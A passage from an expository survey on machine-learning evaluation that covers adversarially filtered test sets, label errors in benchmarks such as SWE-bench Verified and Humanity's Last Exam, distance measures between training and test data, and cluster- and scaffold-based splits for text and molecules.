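Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this effect with 18 language models and four datasets: SNLI, MNLI (which has the same format), and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. They used each model in turn as the adversary, then evaluated all 18 on the resulting test set.

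Phang and colleagues changed AFLite so that it filtered the test set without affecting the models' training. AFLite's linear classifiers learned only from training examples, but in each round the researchers also removed the test examples that these classifiers predicted easily. The 18 models they evaluated had all trained on the unfiltered training set, so any change in their scores comes from the choice of test examples. The results are averages over three training runs and three filtering runs.

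Stronger adversaries produced harder tests for almost all the models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test. After filtering with the strongest adversary, a version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. The effect was smaller on the multiple-choice datasets, where most models stayed far above chance.

The ranking of the models changed from one adversary to the next, most of all on SNLI and MNLI with strong adversaries. Chance explains part of this, because all the models scored between about 35% and 45% on these tests. If a filtered test has 1,000 examples and a model's true accuracy is 40%, sampling error alone can move its score by 3 points in either direction, which is enough to change its rank by several places.

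Chance doesn't explain what happened to the adversaries themselves. When the adversary and the tested model came from the same pretrained model, the tested model nearly always fell in the ranking, often by several places, and it never rose. The two copies had been fine-tuned separately, so they must share weaknesses from their original training. (Likelihood splits showed no such handicap for GPT-2.)

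Phang and colleagues also examined how much human annotators agreed on the remaining examples. Five annotators had labelled each test example in SNLI and MNLI, and the datasets include only examples on which at least three agreed. Agreement was very high among the examples that AFLite removed in its first round. It was lower among those AFLite kept, and it fell almost steadily as the adversary got stronger. So a comparison of two models on such a test depends heavily on examples that people disagree about.

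Phang and colleagues suggest that using several adversaries together might reduce the unfairness to any one of them. This would not solve the problem of disputed examples, because every adversary selected too many of them. For these examples, Phang and colleagues propose collecting more labels and scoring models on how well they predict the spread of human answers.

### Writing examples to defeat a model

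In the other approach, people write new examples while a model answers them. If the model gets an example right, the writer tries again, and the examples it gets wrong go into the dataset. ANLI, a set of sentence pairs from 2020, was collected this way in three rounds. The model was BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large in the second and third. Before each round, the researchers trained the model on SNLI, MNLI and the ANLI examples collected so far, so the writers had to look for new weaknesses.

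Phang and colleagues tested their 18 models on ANLI after training them only on SNLI and MNLI. About half were at chance on the first round, and the stronger ones did clearly better. On the later rounds, almost all were at chance except the largest versions of DeBERTa. RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on these rounds. This was a newly trained copy, and the way the writers chose their examples best explains its low score. But the evidence from written tests is thinner than the evidence from AFLite, because only two of the 18 models had served as adversaries.

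Bowman's talk *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, which builds on a 2021 paper by Samuel Bowman and George Dahl, draws a stronger conclusion. Its main objection is that making a test harder does not make it more representative of the task, because the test covers what the adversary gets wrong. If the adversary handles negation perfectly but often gets dates wrong, the test will be full of dates and contain no negation. A later model that is good with dates but has trouble with negation will then get an excellent score, and nobody will notice the problem.

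Bowman also argues that the absolute scores are meaningless. A model gets 0% on a test made entirely of its own errors, however rare those errors are. A careful reader would also score 0% on a test made only of questions they had got wrong, and that score would not be evidence that they can't read.

This argument is decisive for the adversary and models closely related to it. For other models, the scores are still somewhat informative, since stronger models tended to do better on ANLI and on the filtered multiple-choice tests. Bowman accepts that adversarial examples are useful for training models, analysing their behaviour and comparing the robustness of a known set of them. For benchmarks, he advises first deciding which skills and kinds of text matter, then paying careful annotators to write a representative sample, which can be small, and check every example.

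### Demanding, ambiguous or mislabelled

A model can appear to fail an example because the example is demanding, because it is ambiguous or because its official label is wrong. Only the first is a failure of the model. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of each from well-known datasets. One question asks what got full of ink when someone stirred coffee with a pen. The answer is clearly the coffee, but most of the models tested chose the pen. Another asks whether a baby in a picture is wearing socks, which the picture doesn't show. A third begins "You had 14 bags" and asks how many bags there are, but the official answer is 2.

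Wrong labels are uncommon in most datasets. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) gives an average of 3.3% for ten widely used ones. They can be much more common in a test made of hard examples. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 yes/no questions (3%) have the wrong label, and that researchers build a hard test from every question on which the adversary's answer differs from the label. If the adversary gives the true answer 95% of the time, it gets 485 of the 9,700 correctly labelled questions wrong. It also gives the true answer to 285 of the mislabelled questions, and these count as errors too. The hard test then has 770 questions, and 37% of them have the wrong label.

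| How often the adversary gives the true answer | Correctly labelled questions in the hard test | Mislabelled questions in the hard test | Share mislabelled | Score of a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,940 | 240 | 11% | 89% |
| 95% | 485 | 285 | 37% | 63% |
| 99% | 97 | 297 | 75% | 25% |

A better adversary makes the test harder mainly by removing correctly labelled questions, while the mislabelled ones stay. With the best adversary in the table, a model that never makes a mistake would score 25%. The example assumes that wrong labels occur at random. If annotators make more mistakes on hard questions, a test selected for difficulty will have even more wrong labels.

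This may also explain why Kordi and colleagues found so few label errors among their hardest questions. Their ranking combines thousands of models, many much weaker than the best, so most of the questions ranked hardest are there because weak models get them wrong.

Systematic errors are different because a model can learn them. According to *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors*, error rates above 20% probably come from faulty instructions to annotators, which put the same errors into the training data. A model that learns such an error is then scored as correct for repeating it. AFLite would treat these examples as easy and remove them.

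To find out how much of the remaining error on older benchmarks comes from the models, Vendrow and colleagues gave questions from fifteen benchmarks to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong labels and removed badly written questions. On most of the benchmarks, flawed questions accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. The true number of flaws is probably higher, because the method misses questions on which every model agreed with a wrong label. But even after the corrections, on most of the benchmarks, no model reached 100%. These last few errors shouldn't be dismissed as noise, because some of them followed a pattern. When asked which of two events happened second, several models named the first more than 85% of the time.

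### Label errors in recent benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, also has flaws concentrated among its hard problems. In each problem, a model must repair a piece of software, and automatic tests check the repair. Three engineers reviewed every problem before the benchmark came out in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later review, in which at least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the problem didn't, such as a particular function name, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention.

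That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The audit did not cover the other 362 problems, but o3 solved them consistently, so their tests must accept at least one reasonable solution. A difficulty-based split made from o3's results would have put most of the known flawed problems in the test set.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. The best models already passed 80.3% of the tasks, so they must have passed at least 56 of the 200 that the first review found broken. Some of those passes may be undeserved, because flawed examples can raise scores as well as lower them when their tests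 accept incomplete repairs.

New benchmarks can also contain errors copied from older ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found wrong answers from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro in later benchmarks that reuse their questions, sometimes repeated across many generated variants.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions whose answers are hard to check. Phan and colleagues selected the questions adversarially, accepting only those that leading models had failed. A wrong official answer makes a question more likely to pass this filter, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Phan and colleagues estimate the rate of disagreement among experts at 15.4% overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health.

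For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check all the HLE questions with the help of AI models. They judged 668 sound, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Models gained 30 to 40 percentage points on the questions whose wording or answer they had changed. GPT-5.2, for example, rose from 14.4% to 52.5% on those questions and from 33.4% to 43.3% on the full set of text questions. These two gains imply that about a quarter of the text questions had a fault that could affect the score.

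They also imply that GPT-5.2 scored about 40% on the unchanged questions, so the corrected questions were easier for it than the rest. One possible explanation is that many of the corrected questions had entered the exam only because their original answers were wrong. Another is that some of the unchanged questions, which include the unsettled ones, may still have wrong answers. A third is that some of the new answers may lean towards what AI models tend to say, since models helped to find the faults and suggest repairs.

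The corrections broke one tie but otherwise left the seven models with published scores in the same order. The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 to 4.9 points. On this exam, the faulty questions distorted the models' absolute scores much more than their order.

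## How is the similarity between training and test data measured?

Researchers measure similarity by computing distances between the examples' representations, which are lists of numbers that describe them. Some measures compare the whole training set with the whole test set and give a single number. Others give a number for each test example, usually its distance from the closest training example.

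### Distances between whole sets

The Wasserstein distance treats the two sets as piles of earth and asks for the least work that would turn one pile into the other:

W_p(P, Q) = (min over γ of E‖x − y‖^p)^(1/p)

P and Q are the training and test distributions, ‖x − y‖ is the distance between two representations, and γ ranges over all ways of matching P with Q. If p is 1 and the two sets are the same size, this means pairing each training example with a test example so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible.

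A larger p makes the distance more sensitive to outliers, as *Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable* (2025) notes. For example, adding 1 to each of 100 numbers gives W₁ = 1 and W₂ = 1, while adding 100 to only the largest gives W₁ = 1 and W₂ = 10. So W₁ can be the same for a small change in every example and a large change in one.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the similarity of examples within each set with their similarity across the sets. It uses a kernel k(x, y), a function that is larger for closer examples. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 with distance. The formula for two samples, which *Measure-to-measure Regression with Transformers* (2026) gives without the square on the left, is:

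MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 × mean k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are training examples and y and y′ are test examples. If both sets come from the same distribution, test examples are about as close to training examples as to each other, and the result is near zero. With the kernel −‖x − y‖, the formula gives the energy distance.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with a Gaussian kernel depends heavily on the scale σ. If σ is far larger than all the distances between examples, every kernel value is close to 1, so any two sets look the same. If σ is far too small, each example counts as similar only to itself, and the MMD depends only on the number of examples. Even at a fixed scale, two pairs of distributions with the same MMD can differ in how easy they are to tell apart. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) constructed such pairs, and a statistical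 test on 50 examples distinguished the two distributions more easily in some pairs than in others.

The Fréchet distance reduces each set to the mean μ and covariance Σ of its representations, which are usually a neural network's activations:

d = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If each example is a single number, the formula becomes (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is now the standard deviation. In *Characterizing Generalization under Out-Of-Distribution Shifts in Deep Metric Learning*, Milbich, Sinha and colleagues (2021) calculated this distance for standard splits of photograph collections, where no kind of object appears in both training and test. The distance was 8.6 for cars, compared with 2.3 for a random split, and 52.6 for birds, compared with 4.9. They also built splits to make the training and test sets as different as possible,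 and some of these had distances above 200. By this measure, a test set of new car models was still close to the training set.

The Fréchet distance assumes that the representations follow a normal distribution, so it compares only their means and covariances. For example, a set of numbers that is half −1 and half +1 has a Fréchet distance of zero from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, even though the two have very different shapes.

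Another approach is to train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. Researchers mix equal numbers of training and test examples, train the classifier on part of the mixture, and measure its error rate e on the rest. The proxy A-distance is:

d_A = 2(1 − 2e)

The distance 2(1 − 2e) is 0 if the classifier can only guess (e = 0.5) and 2 if it is never wrong. It approximates the H-divergence. To compute the H-divergence exactly, one would take the share of training examples that a classifier labels as training data, subtract the share of test examples that it labels the same way, find the largest such gap for any classifier of a given type, and double it. Suppose the best classifier labels 80% of the training examples and 30% of the test examples as training data. The gap is 0.5. The error rate is (20% + 30%) / 2 = 25%, so 1 − 2e is also 0.5. *To Annotate or Not?* (Elsahar and Gallé, 2019)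 omits the factor of 2, so its version runs from 0 to 1.

The proxy A-distance measures how easily a classifier can tell the training and test sets apart, not how far apart they are. Once the classifier makes no errors, the measure is at its maximum, and moving the sets further apart doesn't change it. A single trivial difference, such as a watermark on every test image, is enough to produce the maximum value.

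For texts, researchers often compare word frequencies alone. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far the frequencies P(w) and Q(w) of each word w are from their average M(w):

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(w) log(P(w)/M(w)) + ½ Σ Q(w) log(Q(w)/M(w))

With logarithms to base 2, the divergence ranges from 0, if every word is equally frequent in both sets, to 1, if the sets have no words in common. Word order has no effect, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have a divergence of 0.

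None of these numbers identifies what differs between the training and test data. Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2025) argue in *What is Different Between These Datasets?* that people who have to act on a shift need to know this, for instance which type of example has become rarer.

### Distance to the nearest training example

Whole-set measures are poor at finding duplicates. The training and test sets of a random split have almost the same distribution, so the distance between them is small whether or not a third of the test pages have a counterpart in training, as in RVL-CDIP. To find such overlap, researchers compute a distance for each test example y:

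d(y) = min over i of ‖y − xᵢ‖

For text they often take the highest similarity instead of the lowest distance. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) uses Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words two texts share divided by the number of different words in both together. "The dog was happy" and "The beagle was ecstatic" share two words out of six, so their similarity is only 0.33 although they mean nearly the same. (The sentences come from Chang, Halder and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift*.)

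*Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (2026) compared 110 test questions with 174 training questions and 2,564 subtitle passages using four similarity measures. No pair reached 0.8, the threshold for a near-duplicate, on any measure. Copied text is therefore unlikely to explain the test scores, but a thoroughly reworded question could stay below the threshold.

Training examples that resemble the test data don't necessarily help a model, and only an experiment that removes the overlap can show whether they do. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) describes a method for teaching language models to use unfamiliar programming libraries by training them on artificial examples. Deleting the examples most similar to the test tasks had almost the same effect on performance as deleting examples at random. By contrast, scores on RVL-CDIP fell when Larson and Leach removed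 the test pages that had a counterpart in the training set.

Nearest-example distances also ignore how common each type of example is. If the training set is 90% letters and 10% invoices, and the test set contains only invoices, every test page may still have a close neighbour in the training set. A measure that compares the two sets as a whole would reflect the change in proportions.

### An example with the numbers 1 to 8

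Suppose the dataset consists of the numbers 1 to 8. One split puts the odd numbers in the training set and the even numbers in the test set. If we pair 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on, the numbers in each pair differ by 1, so the Wasserstein distance W₁ is 1. For the A-distance, let the classifier be a single threshold that assigns numbers below it to training and numbers above it to test. A threshold between 1 and 2 classifies 1 and all four even numbers correctly but 3, 5 and 7 incorrectly, an accuracy of 62.5%. No other threshold does better, so the error rate is 0.375 and the A-distance is 2(1 − 2 × 0.375) = 0.5.

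Another split puts 1 to 4 in the training set and 5 to 8 in the test set. Each training point is now 4 away from its test partner, and a threshold between 4 and 5 separates the two sets without error, so the A-distance is 2. This looks like a much larger shift.

If we represent each number only by whether it is odd (1) or even (0), the odd–even split has only ones in the training set and only zeros in the test set. In the low–high split, each set has two ones and two zeros, so the training and test sets are identical in this representation.

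| Measure | Odd–even split, by size | Low–high split, by size | Odd–even split, by parity | Low–high split, by parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance (W₁) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| MMD² with the kernel −‖x − y‖ | 0.5 | 5.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Fréchet distance | 1 | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| Accuracy of the best threshold | 62.5% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| A-distance | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Average distance to nearest training number | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 0 |

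Every measure ranks the low–high split as the bigger shift when numbers are represented by size, and as the smaller shift when they are represented by parity. The right representation depends on the task, since size is relevant to estimating quantities and parity to deciding whether a number is divisible by two. A claim that two datasets are similar or different therefore means little without a stated representation. Measured similarity also depends on the type of classifier, since one flexible enough to learn parity could separate odd from even numbers given only their size.

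The raw values also need a reference point, because a nonzero distance does not by itself show a shift. The odd–even split has a Wasserstein distance of 1, the lowest possible for any division of these eight numbers into two groups of four. The average over all such divisions is 1.83, so the odd and even numbers are more alike in size than two random halves usually are.

Larger samples reduce this background distance, but more slowly when the representation has many dimensions. *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026) found that the Wasserstein distance between two separate samples of the same dataset tended to be larger for networks whose activations varied in more dimensions. A simple remedy is to report the distance between two samples of the same data alongside the distance of interest. *VIBE* (2025), a benchmark for search systems,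 does this when comparing the documents in a collection with the queries users might send. In one case, the Fréchet distance was 0.04 between two samples of documents and 0.53 between documents and queries.

### Do these distances predict a fall in accuracy?

If the distance between training and test data predicts the drop in accuracy, developers could estimate how a model will perform on new data without paying people to label it. Elsahar and Gallé tested this on reviews from 23 sources, mostly product categories on Amazon. They trained a model on each source to recognise positive and negative reviews, then tested it on all the others, which gave 506 shifts. To predict the drop for a new source, they fitted a straight line to the distances and drops already known from other sources. They needed the line because a distance can't be read directly as a loss of accuracy, as NAVER LABS Europe's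 *Reducing risks and advancing the decision-making process for Natural language Processing Models* points out.

A baseline that always predicted the average performance drop was off by 5.2 percentage points on average. The proxy A-distance reduced this error to 2.5 points, and to 2.15 when its classifier used the task model's last layer instead of the text. On part-of-speech tagging, the baseline's error was 1.06 points. The ordinary A-distance did slightly worse, at 1.24, and the last-layer version did slightly better, at 0.89.

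Elsahar and Gallé then added a tag to the start of every review that identified it as coming from the old or the new source. The tag has no bearing on whether a review is positive, but it lets a classifier separate the two sets perfectly. The A-distance became useless, with the same error as always predicting the average. The last-layer version also failed, though less so in deeper networks, which seemed to learn to ignore the tag. The fall in the model's average confidence, which is measured without comparing the inputs, still worked, with an error of 2.8 points against 4.35 for always predicting the average.

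*Domain Divergences* (Ramesh Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues, 2020) compared twelve measures over about 130 shifts in three language tasks. The table shows how five of the measures correlate with the drop in performance.

| Measure | Part-of-speech tagging | Finding names | Judging reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Proxy A-distance | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
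| Wasserstein distance | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Cosine distance | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

No measure was best at everything. Cosine distance, a widely used measure based on the angle between two representations, was almost useless for predicting drops in performance, while simple word counts were competitive with neural representations. Even a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation in these drops.

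*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) reports weaker results from a larger test, which covered seven language tasks with several subject areas each. For models fine-tuned on one area and tested on another, the correlation between Jensen–Shannon divergence and the drop in performance was 0.43 and 0.53 in two tasks about opinions in reviews, and between −0.02 and 0.09 in the other five. For large language models such as GPT-4, which were given only a few examples from the first area in their prompt, the correlation never exceeded 0.20. In several tasks there was little drop to predict. In question answering, for example, the average drop was 0.6 points.

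Much of the drop in that study came from some subject areas being harder than others, even for models trained on them. This difference in difficulty correlated with the drop of the fine-tuned models at 0.51 to 0.98. When the researchers instead compared each model with one trained on the new area, which largely removes this effect, the correlation with the divergence rose in every task, to 0.73 in one of the review tasks. Distance between inputs thus better predicts how much performance a model loses by being trained on a different area than how much its score changes between areas.

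Chang and colleagues tested whether a test example's distance from the training set can predict whether a model will get that example wrong. They fine-tuned RoBERTa models on reviews and on MNLI's sentence pairs. They scored each distance measure by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5. Distances computed from the fine-tuned model's activations scored 0.68 to 0.83 on new kinds of data. Measures of vocabulary, grammar and word meaning, which don't use the fine-tuned model, scored only 0.53 to 0.60 combined.

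The order was reversed for predicting accuracy on a whole dataset. On reviews from later years, the activation distances gave 2.4 times the error of assuming no drop in accuracy, while the three language measures combined gave 15% less error than that assumption. The true changes were tiny, so 2.4 times the error was still only about 1.4 points. The activation distances were also slightly better at ranking examples from the original source than at ranking new ones. They seem to pick out examples that are hard for the model, whether or not the data has shifted.

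Some recent results outside language are more encouraging. Morais, Alikhani and colleagues (2026), in *Wireless Dataset Similarity*, studied neural networks that compress measurements of radio channels. A measurement with 32 × 32 entries has 1,024 dimensions, too many to estimate a distribution well from a modest sample, so they first reduced each measurement to a few numbers with UMAP, a method that keeps neighbouring examples close together. The resulting distances between datasets had a correlation above 0.85 with the performance of networks trained on one dataset and tested on another. They used this same correlation to compare candidate distances, so the best figure may be somewhat too high.

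Elyasi, Dadashi Serej and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Shift in Echocardiography*, found a more moderate relationship for models that outline the heart's left ventricle in ultrasound images from six datasets. The most informative distance depended on the representation. Cropping and scaling all the images in the same way greatly improved several of the worst results, so part of what looked like a difference between scanners or patients was a difference in framing. They also warn that a model doesn't necessarily do worst on the dataset that is easiest to tell apart from the others.

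These experiments suggest that a distance measure can be useful for one task and one representation, after calibration on labelled data from several sources. None of these measures has a threshold at which models in general start to fail.

### Changes in labels

Even a well-calibrated distance that uses only the inputs can't detect concept drift (a change in the correct labels). Suppose a model has learned from the numbers 1 to 8 to call those above 4 "large". The new data has the same numbers, but its labelers call only 7 and 8 "large". The model is wrong about 5 and 6, so its accuracy falls to 75%. If the labelers instead keep the original cutoff but swap the names "large" and "small", its accuracy falls to 0%. In both cases the inputs haven't changed, so the distance between the old and new datasets is zero under any representation.

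The theory behind the A-distance makes the gap explicit. A theorem that Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010 limits a model's error on new data:

error on new data ≤ error on original data + ½d + λ

Here d is closely related to the H-divergence, and λ is the lowest total error that any single classifier of the given type can have on the two datasets. If the labels conflict, no classifier can do well on both, and λ is large. Computing λ requires labels for the new data, so Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues assume that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the error, so accuracy may not fall even when d is large.

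Some distances include labels. The optimal transport dataset distance (OTDD) is a Wasserstein distance that also counts how far apart two examples' labels are, representing each label by the inputs that have it. According to *Slicing Wasserstein Over Wasserstein Via Functional Optimal Transport* (2025), earlier experiments found a strong correlation between OTDD and the performance gap when a model moves from one dataset to another. OTDD would be above zero after the change from "above 4" to "above 6", because each label now applies to a different set of numbers. It would still be zero after the swap of names, because the same two groups of numbers remain. Anyone who has labels for the new data can measure an existing model's accuracy on it directly, so these distances are most useful for choosing training data before there is a model to test.

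## How are test sets built to be unlike the training data?

Researchers can use a distance measure to create a split as well as to describe an existing one. A dissimilarity-based split puts examples in the test set because they are far from the training examples in a chosen representation, whether or not any model gets them wrong. The simplest method holds out one region of the data. Stricter methods keep each group of similar examples on the same side of the split, or guarantee a minimum distance between every training example and every test example. Some researchers make a series of splits, with training and test sets that range from very similar to very different.

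### Holding out one region

In their 2020 reply to Gorman and Bedrick, Søgaard and colleagues proposed testing on the part of a dataset with the largest Wasserstein distance from the rest. Finding that part exactly is intractable because even a dataset of 1,000 examples has more than 10²¹⁵ possible test sets of 200. They approximate it by picking one example at random as a centre, putting its nearest neighbours in the test set and leaving everything else for training.

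The split depends on the centre. Suppose the dataset is again the numbers 1 to 8, with two of them in the test set, so that the Wasserstein distance W₁ matches each test number with three training numbers. If the centre is 8, the test set is 7 and 8, and W₁ is 4, the largest possible. If the centre is 4 and the method picks 5 as its neighbour, W₁ is only 2. Test numbers spread through the data, such as 3 and 6, give 1.33. A single approximate split can therefore have a much smaller W₁ than the worst case, so it makes sense to repeat the procedure with several centres.

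Test examples near the border of a held-out region can still be close to training examples. Even in the most extreme split, the test number 7 is right next to 6, which is in the training set. In real data, the border can split a group of near-duplicates between the training and test sets.

### Holding out whole clusters

Splitting a dataset into training and test data does less damage if similar examples stay together. In *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023) divided datasets into clusters and, as far as possible, kept each cluster on one side of the split. They used two collections of social media posts. One has 22,317 Reddit comments, of which 23.5% are hateful. The other, HateXplain, has 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, labelled hateful, offensive or normal.

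One method starts by fine-tuning a language model to classify the posts, then represents each post by the activations from the model's last layer. In some versions, the activations are compressed to 10, 50 or 200 numbers, because distances between very long lists of numbers can be misleading. K-means, a standard algorithm, then groups the posts around k centres. The test set must contain 10% of the posts and have the same mix of labels as the training set, so that a change in the mix can't explain a lower score. The method includes two algorithms for meeting these conditions.

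Subset-Sum-Split looks for clusters whose label counts add up to those wanted in the test set. If the test set should have 24 hateful and 76 harmless posts, for example, the algorithm could combine a cluster of 10 hateful and 30 harmless posts with one of 14 hateful and 46 harmless posts. The chosen clusters may be far apart. The algorithm tries every number of clusters from 3 to 50, and if no combination fits, it fills the gap with posts from another cluster.

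Closest-Split builds the test set from neighbouring clusters, so the training set lacks one connected region. It starts with the cluster farthest from all the others and keeps adding the nearest remaining cluster until another would make the test set too large. It then fills the remaining places with the individual posts closest to the centres of the test clusters.

Züfle and colleagues tested two sizes of BERT, a version of BERT with extra training on abusive Reddit posts, and RoBERTa. They measured F1 for the hateful posts, which combines the share of hateful posts a model finds with the share of posts it flags that are hateful. On random splits of the Reddit data, all four models scored about 82%. On Closest-Split, they mostly scored between 0 and 25%. Subset-Sum-Split also lowered the scores, but the size of the drop varied greatly with the random start of the clustering. On HateXplain,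 where F1 is averaged over the three labels, Closest-Split lowered it by about 36 points, to the level of random guessing or below. A model can score below random guessing on this average if it never predicts one of the labels.

A defective training set could have caused these failures. To check, Züfle and colleagues set aside a random 10% of the posts before making any split. On the held-out HateXplain posts, models trained on Closest-Split did about as well as models trained on a random split, so they had learned the task in general. They could still have failed on the region missing from their training data. That region makes up only about a tenth of the data, so a 36-point drop there would lower the overall score by about four points.

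Splits made with one model's activations were also hard for the other three, though each model did slightly worse on the split made with its own activations. Researchers can therefore compare several models on one split, with less of the unfairness that Phang and colleagues found in adversarial filtering. But all four models are closely related, so this may not hold for models of a different design.

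Züfle and colleagues also looked for a simple property of the splits that would explain the drops. The table shows how six properties correlate with the drop in F1 on Closest-Split.

| Property of the split | Reddit | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap in vocabulary between training and test | 0.24 | −0.51 |
| Length of the test posts | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Number of rare words in the test set | 0.13 | 0.44 |
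| Types of hate keyword underrepresented in training | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Target communities underrepresented in training | – | 0.21 |
| Difference in source (Twitter or Gab) | – | 0.05 |

Only the keyword measure had a statistically significant correlation in both datasets, and it accounted for just 22% of the variation on Reddit and 10% on HateXplain. Züfle and colleagues conclude that these splits would not be easy to reproduce from visible features of the text.

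A map of RoBERTa's activations suggests another explanation. The test posts from HateXplain lay between a region of mostly normal posts and a region of mostly hateful ones, where the model has to draw its boundary. Closest-Split probably tends to select posts from such areas, because fine-tuning separates the labels, and a connected region with the same mix of labels as the whole dataset is likely to be where they meet. Activations from models without fine-tuning, which don't separate the labels in this way, didn't produce comparably hard splits. The method therefore probably selects difficult posts as well as unfamiliar ones. Züfle and colleagues say their splits are likely to underestimate real-world performance and recommend them for research only.

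### Minimum distances between molecules

Two clusters can touch, so a test example may still have a near-copy in the training set. This is a particular concern in chemistry, because drug developers often make long series of molecules that differ only in small details. A model that predicts solubility, for example, can do well on a random split by reproducing the value of a similar molecule in the training set.

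For molecules, the usual method is a scaffold split, one of several that Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction*. A molecule's scaffold consists of its rings and the chains that link them, without the side chains. All molecules with the same scaffold go on the same side of the split.

Two molecules can have different scaffolds and still be very similar. Toluene is a benzene ring with a small side group. Replacing one carbon atom in the ring with nitrogen gives a picoline, which has a different scaffold, so toluene can end up in the training set and the picoline in the test set. Aspirin, on the other hand, has the same scaffold as toluene, although the two molecules have little else in common.

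Other methods compare whole molecules. They describe each molecule by a fingerprint, which is a list of the small fragments it contains. They then calculate the Tanimoto similarity of two molecules, which is Jaccard similarity with fragments in place of words. Butina clustering uses the molecules with the most neighbours above a chosen similarity as centres and groups the others around them. Each group then goes entirely into the training set or the test set. A newer method compresses the fingerprints with UMAP, usually to two numbers per molecule, and clusters the resulting points.

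According to Li and colleagues, an evaluation on 60 cancer cell lines found that models scored significantly higher on scaffold splits than on UMAP splits. They also report two objections that Walters raised to UMAP splits. The map preserves only part of the similarity between molecules, so two molecules that are far apart on the map may still be similar. The clusters also tend to be very uneven in size, which can make scores vary more from one test set to the next.

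*MassSpecGym* (Bushuiev, Bushuiev and colleagues, 2024) sets an explicit minimum distance between training and test molecules. It is a benchmark for identifying molecules from mass spectra, which are measurements of the fragments a molecule breaks into, and contains 231,000 spectra of 29,000 molecules. Most earlier studies only kept molecules with the same two-dimensional structure on one side of the split. Slightly modified versions of a molecule could still be on both sides, so the test sets contained molecules with a Tanimoto similarity above 0.85 to one in training.

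Bushuiev and colleagues instead used an edit distance, which counts the chemical bonds that differ between two molecules. They merged two groups of molecules whenever a molecule in one was fewer than 10 edits from a molecule in the other, and continued until no such groups remained. They then assigned each whole group to the training, validation or test set, so every test molecule is at least 10 edits from every training molecule.

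The drawback of this guarantee is that groups can grow by chaining. If molecule A is 6 edits from B, and B is 7 edits from C, all three go in the same group even if A and C are 13 edits apart. In a dense dataset, such chains could join most molecules into one group and leave few for testing.

Given up to 256 candidate molecules of the same mass, the best model on the benchmark picked the right one 14.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for random choice. When models had to construct the molecule without candidates, none of the baseline models produced a correct answer. The task is hard for human experts too, so these scores don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the split.

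The 10-edit guarantee covers only the labelled data. Bushuiev and colleagues also provide about 4 million molecules without spectra for pretraining, and they removed only those fewer than 2 edits from a test molecule. A model may therefore have trained on structures very close to the test molecules, though without their spectra.

### The edge of the known molecules

A minimum distance keeps near-copies out of the test set, but it doesn't determine which molecules to hold out. In July 2026, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaffold Splits*, proposed holding out the "structural frontier", meaning molecules that are both unusual and isolated. They describe each molecule by physical and chemical properties, and summarise each scaffold group by its median values. Each group s then gets a score:

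q(s) = ½ rank(r) + ½ rank(d)

Here r ranks a group by its distance from the typical group, and d ranks it by its average distance from its ten nearest groups, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A group that ranks above 90% of the others on the first measure and 70% on the second scores about 0.8. The highest-scoring groups supply 20% of the molecules for testing, the next groups supply 10% for validation, and the rest supply 70% for training. The procedure does not use the labels.

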